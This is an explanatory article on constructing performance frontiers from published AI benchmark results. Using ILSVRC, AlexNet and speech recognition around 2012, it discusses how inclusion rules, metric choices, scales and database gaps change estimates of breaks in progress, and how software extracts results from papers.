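# Constructing a performance frontier from published AI results

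## What a performance frontier is and why 2012 matters

A performance frontier is the best score any system had achieved on a benchmark by each date. Researchers build frontiers from published results to see how fast an area of artificial intelligence has advanced and whether its pace has changed. The classic example is the period around 2012, when researchers in image and speech recognition switched to deep neural networks and error rates on some well-known benchmarks seemed to fall abruptly. How abrupt the fall looks depends heavily on which results are included and what dates they are given.

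### Benchmarks, records and the running best

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that together represent a task and that a research community has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. The dataset always includes a test set, the examples used to evaluate a system, and often a training set from which the system learns. The metric summarizes performance on the test set as a single number.

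The most important benchmark for 2012 is the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), a yearly image-labelling contest that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers collected photographs from the web and had people label each one from a list of 1,000 categories. Teams trained their systems on about 1.2 million labelled images, then submitted up to five guesses for each unlabelled test image. The main metric, top-5 error, is the share of test images whose correct label is not among the five guesses. The stricter top-1 error counts only the first guess. Speech researchers instead use word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript as a percentage of the words spoken. If a transcript of a 100-word passage has six wrong words, three missing and one added,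 its word error rate is 10%.

Raji and colleagues trace shared tests of this kind to speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s, when IBM and the US defence research agency DARPA promoted a common format: a public training set, a group of competitors and a referee who scores them all. In the early 1990s, before face recognition had such a test, there was "no method to make informed comparisons among various algorithms", according to the US standards institute. Raji and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the scores. ILSVRC measures how well a system assigns 1,000 labels to one particular set of photographs, so a break in its frontier shows a change in that skill, and any claim about machine vision in general needs further argument.

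A frontier is built from a list of results. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), an early attempt to collect such lists for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, treated each result as a score on a given metric, by a particular team, at a particular time. A record is a result that beats every earlier eligible result. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which results are eligible, so the person building the frontier has to state inclusion rules, the conditions that a result must meet to count.

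Five invented error rates are enough to show the mechanics.

| System | Year | Error | Best so far | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2006 | 40% | 40% | Yes, as the first result |
| B | 2007 | 42% | 40% | No |
| C | 2008 | 36% | 36% | Yes |
| D | 2010 | 37% | 36% | No |
| E | 2012 | 24% | 24% | Yes |

The frontier is the fourth column. At any date it equals the lowest error among all eligible results up to that date (or the highest score, for a metric such as accuracy, where more is better). B and D therefore don't affect it, even though D may have been excellent research, perhaps far cheaper to run than C. Under the usual rule, stated in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a new system counts only if it is strictly better than everything released before it, so ties are excluded too.

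A frontier built this way never gets worse. It stays flat until a new best result moves it. The flat stretches are harder to interpret than the steps because they can have several causes. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) lists three: the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, or scores have reached the highest value that the test allows. Plotting the discarded results as dots around the line, as the paper does, helps to distinguish these causes. Many dots just under a flat line mean that people were trying and failing to beat the best result, while an absence of dots may only mean that nobody was trying.

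### What changed around 2012

Until about 2012, the leading image recognition systems worked in stages. A program first computed features, which are numerical descriptions of small patches of the image, using methods that engineers had designed by hand. A common one, SIFT, records the directions in which brightness changes within a patch. The program then combined these descriptions into one long list of numbers for the whole image, and a fairly simple classifier learned from labelled examples which lists went with which labels. The winners of the first two ILSVRC contests built systems of this general type.

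A deep neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and passes it through a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the errors on labelled examples, and the early layers learn to do the job of the old hand-designed features. AlexNet, which won ILSVRC-2012 under the team name SuperVision, started from raw pixel values and had about 60 million weights in eight layers. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards, according to Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

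Neural networks were a decades-old idea and out of favour before 2012. In a prologue to a 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recalled that a leading vision conference had rejected a paper from Yann LeCun's group on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Opinion changed quickly after AlexNet achieved a top-5 error of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Russakovsky and colleagues call 2012 a "turning point" and count 24 teams in the 2013 contest, compared with 21 in the previous three contests combined. The vast majority of the 2013 entries used deep convolutional networks like AlexNet, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image.

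In speech recognition the change began earlier and took longer. In the standard system, a hidden Markov model handled order and timing by representing speech as a chain of unobserved states, each a fragment of a speech sound. A Gaussian mixture model calculated how well a short slice of sound fitted each state, using a sum of bell curves to describe the state's typical audio. Researchers kept the hidden Markov model and replaced the mixture model with a deep network. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reviews results from four research groups. The first successes came in 2009 on TIMIT, a small benchmark for recognising individual speech sounds, and large-vocabulary tasks followed. On recordings from Microsoft's Bing voice search, a deep network got 69.6% of sentences right, compared with 63.8% for a strong mixture system.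 On Switchboard, a benchmark of recorded telephone conversations, word error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5%.

That last pair of numbers shows a large difference between two methods, but not a step in the frontier. The 27.4% belonged to a baseline, a mixture system trained on the same 309 hours of speech as the network to make the comparison fair. Hinton and colleagues also report that a combination of several mixture systems, trained on nearly seven times as much audio, scored 18.6%, a tenth of a point worse than the network. The results on TIMIT are similar. The best mixture system in their comparison got 21.7% of speech sounds wrong and the best network 20.5%, at the end of a list of older methods that began at 27.3%.

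So a field can change methods without much of a break in its performance frontier. Deep networks plainly replaced the older methods in both fields within a few years, but only a frontier can show whether the best available scores also departed from their earlier trend.

### A jump or a faster pace

A "break" can be either a jump, which is a one-time change in level, or a change of rate, which is a lasting change in progress per year.

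Suppose the error rate on a benchmark has long fallen by 2 points a year. In one scenario, it drops 10 points at once and then continues to fall by 2 points a year. In another, it starts falling by 4 points a year, with no sudden drop. After five years, the error rate is down 20 points in both scenarios, so someone who looked only at the start and at year five could not tell them apart. After ten years, it is down 30 points in the first and 40 in the second.

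Statisticians who study series with an interruption, such as the start of a new policy, separate the two effects in one equation. In the form that appears in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, with simpler notation, it is:

Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D + β₃(t − T)D + ε

Y is the score at time t, T is the time of the interruption, and D is 0 before the interruption and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level, and β₁ is the yearly rate of change before the interruption. β₂ is the jump in the score at the interruption. β₃ is the change in the yearly rate, and its effect grows as t moves past T. The last term, ε, is noise. The jump and the change in rate can occur together.

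The distinction between a jump and a change of rate matters most for forecasting. A forecaster can keep using the old rate after a pure jump, starting from the new level, but after a change of rate, predictions based on the old rate get worse every year. Jumps also matter because they leave little time to prepare. AI Impacts, a research group, searched the history of technology for jumps to help with reasoning about abrupt progress in AI (*Discontinuous progress in history*).

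The 2012 result could be a one-time jump or the start of a faster rate of progress. If a better method arrived all at once, we would expect a jump. But Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton thought that their results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets", and a method that keeps turning more computing power into lower error should change the rate. Russakovsky and colleagues report that classification error almost halved again between the 2013 and 2014 contests, which favours a change of rate, at least for those years. A single surprising result cannot settle the question. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* keeps the old trend after one unexpectedly good point and starts a new, faster trend only after a second.

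The same question has come up again about language models. Epoch AI compared several curves on four measures of AI capability. On three of them, the best fit was two separate lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for the rest. The reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. On the fourth measure, a single straight line fitted best. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on one scale, found that the rate of progress rose in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling that the paper had set as its threshold for an acceleration.

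### Why single results weigh so much

Epoch AI tested a curve only when it had at least four or five data points to fit it to. ILSVRC had too few by 2012. The contest had run only twice before AlexNet, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. AI Impacts looked at this series and called the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". The contest wasn't held in earlier years, so the series can't be extended backwards. Such short series are common. Of the 3,765 vision and language benchmarks that Ott and colleagues examined, only about half had results at three or more different dates.

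With so few records, a single result can easily create or remove a break, as the invented scores show. Dividing system E's improvement by the average yearly gain between the first and last records before it gives the number of years of progress at the earlier pace that E represents.

| Change to the list | Earlier pace (points a year) | Gain at E (points) | Gain in years of earlier progress | Years since the previous record |
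|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Remove C | 0.75 | 13 | about 17 | 2 |
| Date C to 2007 | 4 | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Add a 28% result from 2011 | 2.4 | 4 | under 2 | 1 |

E has the same score and date in every row, but how it compares with the earlier trend depends on the other results. With the full list, E is a little ahead of schedule. Without C, the mediocre D becomes a record, the earlier pace drops to less than half, and E looks revolutionary. Moving C one year earlier puts E behind schedule, with three years' worth of progress after five years. Adding a forgotten result from 2011 makes E look much less dramatic.

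Each of these changes corresponds to a decision about how to handle real results. The first is which test set and metric define the benchmark, since scores on different ones do not belong in the same list. The second is which sources to include. A frontier built only from contest entries will miss a strong result that appeared only in a journal, such as a 28% from 2011. System C might be an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several separately trained models, or its makers might have used training data beyond what the benchmark provides. A rule against either would remove it. C might also have appeared first as a preprint, a paper posted publicly before peer review, and a year later in conference proceedings. The choice between the first and third rows of the table then depends on whether preprints count and which date is used for a result that has more than one.

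## Fixing the test set, the metric and the measure of a break

Two scores can differ because one system is better or because one test is easier. A performance frontier should show only differences between systems, so all its scores must come from the same test set and use the same metric. ILSVRC meets this condition only loosely.

### A contest with changing categories

ILSVRC had 1,000 categories every year, but some of them changed between years. In 2011 the organisers added a task in which systems had to mark where the object was, and a category such as "New Zealand beach" has no clear location. Russakovsky and colleagues report that 321 categories changed that year. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with dog breeds, to test finer distinctions. Only 639 categories appeared in all five contests from 2010 to 2014.

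| Contest | Categories | Training images | Test images | Winner's top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | First list | 1,261,406 | 150,000 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 321 changed | 1,229,413 | 100,000 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 90 replaced with dog breeds | 1,281,167 | 100,000 | 16.4% |

Russakovsky and colleagues compare the years anyway, arguing that the scale of the dataset stayed the same, "making the results comparable across the years". The argument has some merit. More categories give a system more ways to go wrong, and more training images give it more to learn from, so keeping both numbers steady removes two obvious distortions. The dataset did not change after 2012, so comparisons from then on don't need the argument. Measuring the 2012 break does, because it requires the scores from 2010 and 2011.

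The argument's weakness is that difficulty depends on which categories are in the test as well as how many there are. *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2010) reports results for four standard methods on several sets of categories. Accuracy was more than three times as high on 200 randomly chosen categories as on 134 kinds of fungus, whereas a tenfold increase in the number of categories only roughly halved accuracy. The order of difficulty of the sets was the same for all four methods. Most wrong answers are easy to rule out. A competent system might confuse a German shepherd with a husky, but not with a dishrag. Three of the paper's four authors also helped to organise ILSVRC.

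ILSVRC replaced only some of its categories, so the effect there must be much smaller than the gap between fungi and a random set. Every category had the same number of test images, so the overall error is the average of the errors on the 1,000 categories. If the 321 new categories of 2011 were on average 1.6 points harder or easier than the ones they replaced, the overall error would move by about half a point. Groups of categories differ by far more than 1.6 points. In *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2010*, Berg, Li and Deng (2010) report that the top-5 error, averaged over all submissions, including weak ones, was 62% on the 31 dog categories and 35% on 12 geological formations.

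These figures suggest that the two changes distort the break in opposite directions. If the beaches and similar scenes that disappeared in 2011 were easy, the 2011 test was harder than the 2010 test, and real progress between those years exceeded the 2.4 points in the table. That would make AlexNet look less exceptional. The dog breeds probably made the 2012 test harder again, so AlexNet's improvement may have been more than 9.4 points. The contest scores are only weak evidence of this. Xerox's research centre won in 2011 with an error rate of 25.8% and had 27.1% in 2012, which is consistent with a harder test. But the University of Amsterdam improved from 31.0% to 29.6%, and either team may have changed its system.

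A cleaner way to measure the effect of a dataset change is to run one system on both versions. Russakovsky and colleagues did this for ILSVRC's object detection task, where the training set grew between 2013 and 2014. When the team retrained the 2013 winner's system on the larger set and changed nothing else, its score on the task's accuracy measure rose from 22.6% to 26.3%. More data could therefore explain roughly 4 points of the 21-point improvement between the two winners. For image classification, they justify comparing the years by scale alone. A stricter method is to score every system on the 2010 test set, whose labels the organisers later released. Some published results make that possible.

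### Which number to copy

Even with a fixed test set, a results table can contain several numbers for the same system. ILSVRC's organisers gave each image only one official label, although a photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple. They therefore allowed five guesses, so that a system would not lose a point for naming the apple first. In symbols:

top-5 error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

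N is the number of test images, and dᵢⱼ is 0 if guess j for image i matches the official label and 1 if it doesn't. The metric takes the minimum over the five guesses, so one correct guess is enough.

Top-5 and top-1 error give very different scores. In 2010 the lowest top-5 error was 28% and the lowest top-1 error was 47%, according to Berg and colleagues. Someone who copied the top-1 score for one year and the top-5 score for the next would create an artificial fall of 19 points, twice the size of AlexNet's. Russakovsky and colleagues found that both measures ranked the competing systems in the same order, and from 2012 the contest used only top-5. The same systems therefore set the records under either measure, but the steps between records can differ in size, so a break in top-1 error may not match one in top-5.

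A metric can also change while its name stays the same. ILSVRC's early contests had a third measure, hierarchical error, which penalised a system more for confusing a dog with a container ship than for confusing two breeds of dog. In 2010 the penalty was the height, in ImageNet's tree of categories, of the lowest category containing both the predicted and the correct label. The best system averaged 2.11. The 2011 rules divided this height by the maximum possible, so no score could exceed 1 (ImageNet, 2011). Combining the two years' scores without converting them would show the error falling by more than half.

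Published scores also differ in whether they come from the validation set or the test set. Each contest came with 50,000 validation images, whose labels the organisers published so that teams could check their systems during development. They kept the test labels hidden until the contest was over, and from 2011 they didn't release them at all. Both sets were drawn at random from the same pool of photographs, so a system developed without either should do about equally well on both. But teams use validation images to adjust settings and choose between versions, which tends to make validation scores too optimistic. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton found that AlexNet's validation and test errors differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Other teams may have tuned harder, so it's safest to note which set each score comes from and to use only one of them on a given curve.

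A database of published results can be inconsistent about whether higher or lower scores on a metric are better. Ott and colleagues checked the metrics in their collection, which they built from the results database Papers With Code. They found 662 with a clear direction and 87 for which higher scores seemed to be better on some benchmarks and worse on others. They attributed the conflicts to poor data quality and resolved them by hand.

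Getting a metric's direction wrong can produce a believable chart. Suppose that someone lists each ILSVRC team's best top-5 error but tells the software that higher is better. The records are then 78.7% in 2010, 82.0% in 2013 and 99.5% in 2014, which looks like steady progress towards perfect accuracy. AlexNet doesn't appear. The last figure reveals the mistake, because 99.5% is exactly the error rate of five random guesses among 1,000 labels. Comparing the best and worst scores with random guessing is a quick check for any benchmark.

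Units need the same care. ImageNet (2012) lists AlexNet's error as the fraction 0.16422. If this were entered unconverted in a column of percentages, it would read as an error of about 0.16%, a record no later system could realistically beat.

### Excess years

Once the scores are comparable, there has to be some way to say how large a jump is. A fall of 9.4 points means little without knowing how fast the error was falling before. AI Impacts therefore measures a jump in years of earlier progress and subtracts the time that actually passed:

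excess years = (jump ÷ earlier yearly rate) − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' example, the previous record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had averaged 2 units a year. A new record of 800 units is a jump of 200, or 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. It took five years, so the excess is 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed time matters for series with long flat stretches. If nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, the excess is zero.

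The earlier rate is the total progress between the first and last points of the chosen stretch, divided by the years between them. AI Impacts requires at least two earlier points, and ILSVRC had exactly two.

For AlexNet, the jump was 25.8 − 16.4 = 9.4 points. The earlier rate was 28.2 − 25.8 = 2.4 points a year, and one year had passed. The result is 9.4 ÷ 2.4 − 1 = 2.9 excess years.

AI Impacts also applied the same formula to the error's logarithm and to its reciprocal (1 divided by the error).

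| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Earlier yearly gain | Jump in 2012 | Excess years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error (%) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Log base 2 of error (%) | 4.818 | 4.689 | 4.036 | 0.128 | 0.654 | 4.1 |
| 1 ÷ error (as a fraction) | 3.546 | 3.876 | 6.098 | 0.330 | 2.222 | 5.7 |

Rounded to whole years, these are AI Impacts' published figures of 3, 4 and 6.

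### Which scale to use

Each scale contains an assumption about what steady progress looks like. On the raw scale, steady progress means that the error falls by the same number of points every year. This is the easiest assumption to explain, and it uses the scores as people normally report them. But it can't hold for long, because at 2.4 points a year the error would have reached zero in 2022 and then become negative.

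Steady progress on the logarithmic scale means that the error falls by the same proportion every year, here about 8.5%, and never reaches zero. Going from 50% to 25% counts as much as going from 2% to 1%. The reciprocal of the error is the average number of images per mistake. In 2010 the best system made one mistake in every 3.5 images, and in 2012 AlexNet made one in every 6.1. Steady progress on the reciprocal scale adds the same number of images per mistake each year, so each halving of the error takes twice as long as the one before.

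AI Impacts considers the logarithm and the reciprocal more plausible than the raw error. It expects going from 50% wrong to 49% to be easier than going from 2% to 1%, although both are improvements of one point. This seems right in general, but it doesn't help to choose between the logarithm and the reciprocal, and two earlier scores can't do so either. Extending the trend by one year gives a 2012 error of 23.4% on the raw scale, 23.6% on the logarithmic and 23.8% on the reciprocal. The choice of scale hardly affects the error predicted for 2012, but it does affect how long the old trend would have taken to reach 16.4%, which lies far outside the range of the earlier scores.

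The scale also affects what kind of break there seems to be. The winning error fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. In percentage points, the error fell by 9.4 in 2012, 4.7 in 2013 and 5.0 in 2014, which looks like a one-time jump followed by progress at about twice the old rate. In proportional terms, AlexNet cut the error by 36%, and the next two winners cut it by an average of 36% a year. On the logarithmic scale, 2012 looks like the first year of a faster trend, with no separate jump.

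### The ten-year threshold

None of the three results for AlexNet reaches ten years, the minimum for what AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a substantial discontinuity. The project covered 38 technological trends and found at least one jump of this size in 20 of them. Nuclear weapons, for instance, represented about 7,000 years of earlier progress in explosive energy per unit of weight.

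But ten years is a demanding threshold for a benchmark with a two-year history. On the raw scale, even a system with no errors would have gained only 25.8 points in 2012. That equals 10.75 years of earlier progress, or 9.75 excess years, so no result that year could have counted as a discontinuity. To reach the threshold, AlexNet would have needed an error rate of about 9.7% on the logarithmic scale or 13.3% on the reciprocal scale. Those results were at least possible, and the 2013 winner's 11.7% would have been enough on the reciprocal scale if it had come a year earlier. AI Impacts' negative finding therefore rules out an enormous jump on the logarithmic and reciprocal scales but is almost uninformative on the raw scale.

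### Half a point in 2010

All three results also depend on the small difference of 2.4 points between the 2010 and 2011 winners. The next table shows the results with the 2010 score half a point higher and half a point lower, and the other two scores unchanged.

| 2010 error | Gain from 2010 to 2011 | Excess years, raw | Excess years, logarithm | Excess years, reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.7% | 1.9 points | 3.9 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
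| 28.2% (actual) | 2.4 points | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 28.7% | 2.9 points | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.7 |

Changing a score of about 28% by half a point moves the raw result from 2.9 years to either 2.2 or 3.9. If the 2010 winner had scored 27.2%, one point better than it did, AlexNet would have passed the ten-year threshold on the reciprocal scale.

An uncertainty of half a point is realistic here. Luck in which photographs ended up in the test sets explains only part of it, because with at least 100,000 images in each test, it would typically shift the difference between the two years by about 0.2 points. Small decisions by the teams matter more. ImageNet's 2010 results page lists another entry from the winning team, with the same kinds of image features and classifier, at 28.8%. If the team had submitted only that entry, the 2010 record would have been 0.6 points higher and AlexNet's excess on the raw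 scale would have been about 2 years. The new categories of 2011 could easily have had an effect of similar size.

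## Collecting the results: databases, their gaps and what to record

Nobody has a complete list of the results on any popular benchmark. Scores are scattered across papers, contest websites and technical reports, so most analysts start from a list someone else has compiled. For image recognition, they can choose between small lists that volunteers made by hand and one very large database, Papers with Code, which closed in 2025. These sources tend to cover recent years much better than the years before 2012, where a missing result most distorts an estimate of the earlier trend.

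### Lists made by hand

Rodrigo Benenson started *Who is the best at X?* out of frustration with papers that omitted the best existing methods from their comparisons. Volunteers sent in results for standard computer vision benchmarks, and Benenson checked each entry once. The list has 50 results for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 49 for CIFAR-10 (very small colour photographs). For ILSVRC, it only links to another website.

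The site's image classification tables, *Classification datasets results*, give the score, the paper's title, the venue and the year, which is enough for a rough frontier. However, the CIFAR-10 table includes a human score among those of the AI systems. "Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10", listed under 2011, reports the accuracy of a person who labelled the images. That score, 94%, is higher than any system's before 2015. The best system's accuracy rose from 80% in 2011 to 90.5% in 2012, so the error rate fell from 20% to 9.5%. A program that kept the best score to date, including the human one, would draw a flat line from 2011 to 2015 and hide this apparent break.

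Even without the human score, the table can't show whether progress in 2012 was unusual. Its only two machine results from before 2012 are both from 2011, so there is no earlier rate of progress to compare with. The table has no results from before 2012 for CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 categories.

In their 2017 notebook for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Eckersley and Nasser merged Benenson's list with seven others, including Gabriel Synnaeve's collection of speech recognition results. The notebook has three levels: a problem, such as image classification; the metrics for that problem, usually tied to a particular test set; and the measurements on each metric.

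During the merger, the import program skipped 34 object detection results from Benenson's list, according to a log still displayed in the notebook. They date from 2010 to 2014, when deep networks came into use for this task. On one of the skipped benchmarks, the best score in the list rose from 29.0% in 2012 to 59.2% in 2014, a possible break that the notebook's charts don't show.

Merged lists also share their mistakes. If one list copied a score from another, their agreement is not evidence that the score is right.

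Eckersley and Nasser asked contributors mainly for results that were at or near the frontier when published. Their rule was to date each result by the first version of the paper that contained it, but they admitted that they had not checked this carefully for roughly the first 100 entries. The project stopped after 2017.

Researchers still collect results by hand when they need good data. For *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues had 23 researchers record the properties and top scores of 60 language benchmarks. A second person reviewed each entry, and a final audit checked for inconsistencies between benchmarks. These checks are much more thorough than Benenson's single check, but they can't supply scores missing from the leaderboards. Akhtar and colleagues limited their analysis to the top five models on each benchmark, partly because many leaderboards were incomplete.

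### Papers with Code and what remains of it

Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched Papers with Code in 2018, and Facebook bought it in December 2019, according to Coursera. The site linked machine learning papers to their code and collected their scores in public tables that anyone could contribute to.

*Image Classification on MNIST*, an unofficial copy of one of these tables, shows that the site recorded the model, its score, whether it used extra training data, the paper, the date and the code. The full dates and the extra-data column improved on Benenson's tables, but no column recorded how many models produced a score. EnsNet, in second place with an error of 0.16%, is an ensemble, and only its name distinguishes it from the single networks around it.

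The most thorough reworking of this data is the Intelligence Task Ontology, which Ott and colleagues used for their study of 3,765 benchmarks. An ontology is a structured catalogue of things and the relations between them. The team converted an export of Papers with Code from July 2022 and organised its tasks and metrics by hand. This makes it much easier to find all the benchmarks for one task, but any record missing from Papers with Code is missing from the ontology too.

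Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed the site in July 2025. Coursera gives the date as 24 July, while CodeSOTA, a competing service, gives 24–25 July in *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*. The live tables disappeared, along with the interface that let other programs query them. The data survives in Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, whose files Hugging Face dates to the end of July. The Papers with Code account on GitHub, a site for sharing software, also still offers the full dataset.

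The archive's file of evaluation tables has only about 2,250 rows. Ott and colleagues had already found more benchmarks than that in vision and language alone, so a row must often hold several benchmarks. A user has to separate these before building a frontier. For research on 2012, a frozen database is nearly as useful as a live one. The main loss is that volunteers can no longer correct it or add old results.

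A successor from a member of Hugging Face's open-source team appeared in May 2026, and *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) describes its first week. AI agents read the papers and extract the scores, and Niels checks the results. The site then had about 3,000 results, beginning with models in Hugging Face's software library. Most of these models are recent, so the site helps little with the years before 2012.

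### How many records are missing?

Ott and colleagues tried to measure how complete Papers with Code was. They drew 20 datasets at random from it, ten for language and ten for vision, and used Google Scholar to find 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them. They then read a random sample of 365 citing papers, of which 14 (3.84%) reported a new record.

If the same share holds for all 7,595 papers, about 291 of them contain records. Papers with Code had records from 95 papers, or about a third of that estimate.

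An estimate that depends on 14 papers can't be precise. Ott and colleagues chose the sample size to give a margin of error of 5%, but a sample of 365 has a margin of five percentage points only when the true share is near one half. When the share is about 4%, the margin is smaller in percentage points but very large relative to the share itself. A suitable 95% interval for a small share is Wilson's:

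(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 14/365, n is 365 and z is 1.96, the usual value for 95% confidence. The interval runs from 2.3% to 6.3%, which corresponds to 175 to 481 papers with records. Coverage could therefore be from 20% to 54%.

The study's wording allows another reading. The readers were looking for results that were records at the time and were not yet in Papers with Code. If the 14 papers include only such missing records, then 291 is the number of missing papers, and the total is 291 plus the 95 known ones.

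| What the 14 papers are | Estimated papers with records | Coverage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers with records in the sample | 291 | 33% | 20–54% |
| Only those missing from Papers with Code | 386 | 25% | 16–35% |

These intervals account only for chance in sampling the 365 papers. The method may also have counted too many records. The team identified records by comparing each score with Papers with Code, so a mediocre result could count as a record if the database lacked an earlier, better one. That would make coverage look worse than it was. On the other hand, all 20 datasets came from Papers with Code, so the study could not detect benchmarks missing from the database.

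Ott and colleagues considered coverage of a third good enough for studying thousands of benchmarks together, but it is much less reassuring for a single frontier with a handful of records.

### What a gap does to the earlier trend

The study gives one coverage figure for all years, but coverage before 2012 was probably lower. Papers with Code started in 2018, and the number of benchmarks with results in the database began to rise only in 2013. Ott and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis that found some bias towards recent work, although most of the missing papers had few citations.

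If a benchmark had five records before 2012, and each had an independent one-in-three chance of being in the database, there would be a 46% chance that the database contained fewer than two of them. AI Impacts requires at least two to calculate an earlier rate. Famous results are more likely to be included than this assumes. But if the real records are missing, weaker results take their place, and a rate can still be calculated from those.

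Benenson's MNIST table goes back to 2002, so it can be used to test the effect of gaps. Its records are 0.56% in 2002, 0.40% in 2003, 0.39% in 2006, 0.35% in 2010 and 0.23% in 2012. The next table gives the excess years for the 2012 result, on the raw scale, after some older results are removed.

| Results removed | Earlier pace (points a year) | Gain in 2012 (points) | Years since previous record | Excess years |
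|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.026 | 0.12 | 2 | 2.6 |
| All before 2006 | 0.010 | 0.12 | 2 | 10.0 |
| All before 2009 | 0.180 | 0.12 | 2 | −1.3 |
| Only the 2010 record | 0.043 | 0.16 | 6 | −2.2 |

Leaving out the results from before 2006 removes the rapid early progress. The remaining trend is almost flat, so the 2012 result reaches AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Starting the list in 2009 instead drops the 0.39% from 2006, so a mediocre 0.53% from 2009 becomes the first record, and the fall to 0.35% a year later looks extremely fast.

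MNIST is an extreme case because its error rates were already very low. Its 2006 and 2010 records differ by four of the 10,000 test images. But ILSVRC was just as sensitive to a half-point change in its 2010 score.

The best remedy is to search specifically for old results. Record papers usually include comparisons with earlier work, and their references lead further back. Benenson complains about missing competitors, so these comparisons alone may miss some results. The dataset's own website may list others. Benenson's MNIST table, for example, refers readers to the original dataset page for more results.

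### How well software reads papers

Software can do much of the collecting. Researchers measure its accuracy with precision (P), the share of extracted results that are correct, and recall (R), the share of the papers' results that it finds. They often combine the two as F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high.

Papers with Code used a system called AxCell (Kardas, Czapla and colleagues, 2020) to extract results from papers. AxCell starts with a paper's LaTeX source, the text file used to typeset it. It picks out the tables that contain results, then labels each cell as a dataset, a metric, the paper's own model, a competing model or something else. It uses the surrounding text to match each number to a known leaderboard, then discards competitors' scores and keeps the paper's best score on each leaderboard.

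AxCell had a precision of 37.4% and a recall of 23.2%, for an F1 of 28.7%, when the task, dataset, metric and score all had to be correct. Papers with Code therefore used it only to make suggestions to human editors. In a test of cell labelling across ten subject areas, precision was lowest for speech recognition, where AxCell did poorly at distinguishing a paper's own models from competing ones. Confusing the two is a serious mistake when building a frontier, because it gives an old score the date of a new paper.

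General-purpose language models improved on this. Timmer, Wan and Hou (2025), in *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards*, report that 2024 work using GPT-4 reached an F1 of about 70% for score extraction. They also warn that such figures depend on the method of averaging. When they repeated one experiment, recall was 47.5% averaged over papers and 34.9% with all the results pooled.

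By 2026, copying numbers from papers was no longer the difficult part of collecting results. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers about learning from networks of connected data. Ritzert also compared the numbers that six models extracted from ten papers. Excluding one dataset with unit problems, only 30 of 16,298 pairwise comparisons showed a difference larger than rounding.

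The models differed much more in which rows they included. A table may list several variants of a method, and some may be ablations, versions with a part removed to see what it contributes. Ritzert's full system had a precision of 99.2% but a recall of 63.9% when checked against hand-made annotations of ten papers. Ritzert had designed it to reject doubtful results, and it sometimes dropped individual rows from a table while keeping the rest.

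Ten papers is a small sample, and AxCell was tested on different papers covering a wider range of subjects, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. But the main weakness has shifted from wrong entries to missing ones.

At 99.2% precision, about eight entries in every thousand are wrong. A frontier is unusually sensitive to these errors because a score that is wrongly too good becomes a record, and later genuine records that don't beat it are left out. Checking every apparent record against the original paper solves most of this problem and takes little time, since a benchmark rarely has more than a few dozen records.

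Low recall is harder to fix for older work. AxCell and Ritzert's system both need LaTeX source, which they get from the preprint site arXiv. Ritzert found that only about 80% of papers from three leading conferences in 2022–2024 were on arXiv. Posting there was much less common in computer vision before 2012, so someone studying that period will need software that can read PDFs or will have to collect the results by hand.

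Language models are also less reliable on the details that inclusion rules depend on. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) used one to record how 312 papers ran their evaluations. The model had to quote the relevant passage or mark the information as missing. People agreed with about 88% of the answers they checked. Ritzert needed a more capable model than the main one to find how many times each experiment was repeated, because papers often mention this only in an appendix.

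### One row per result

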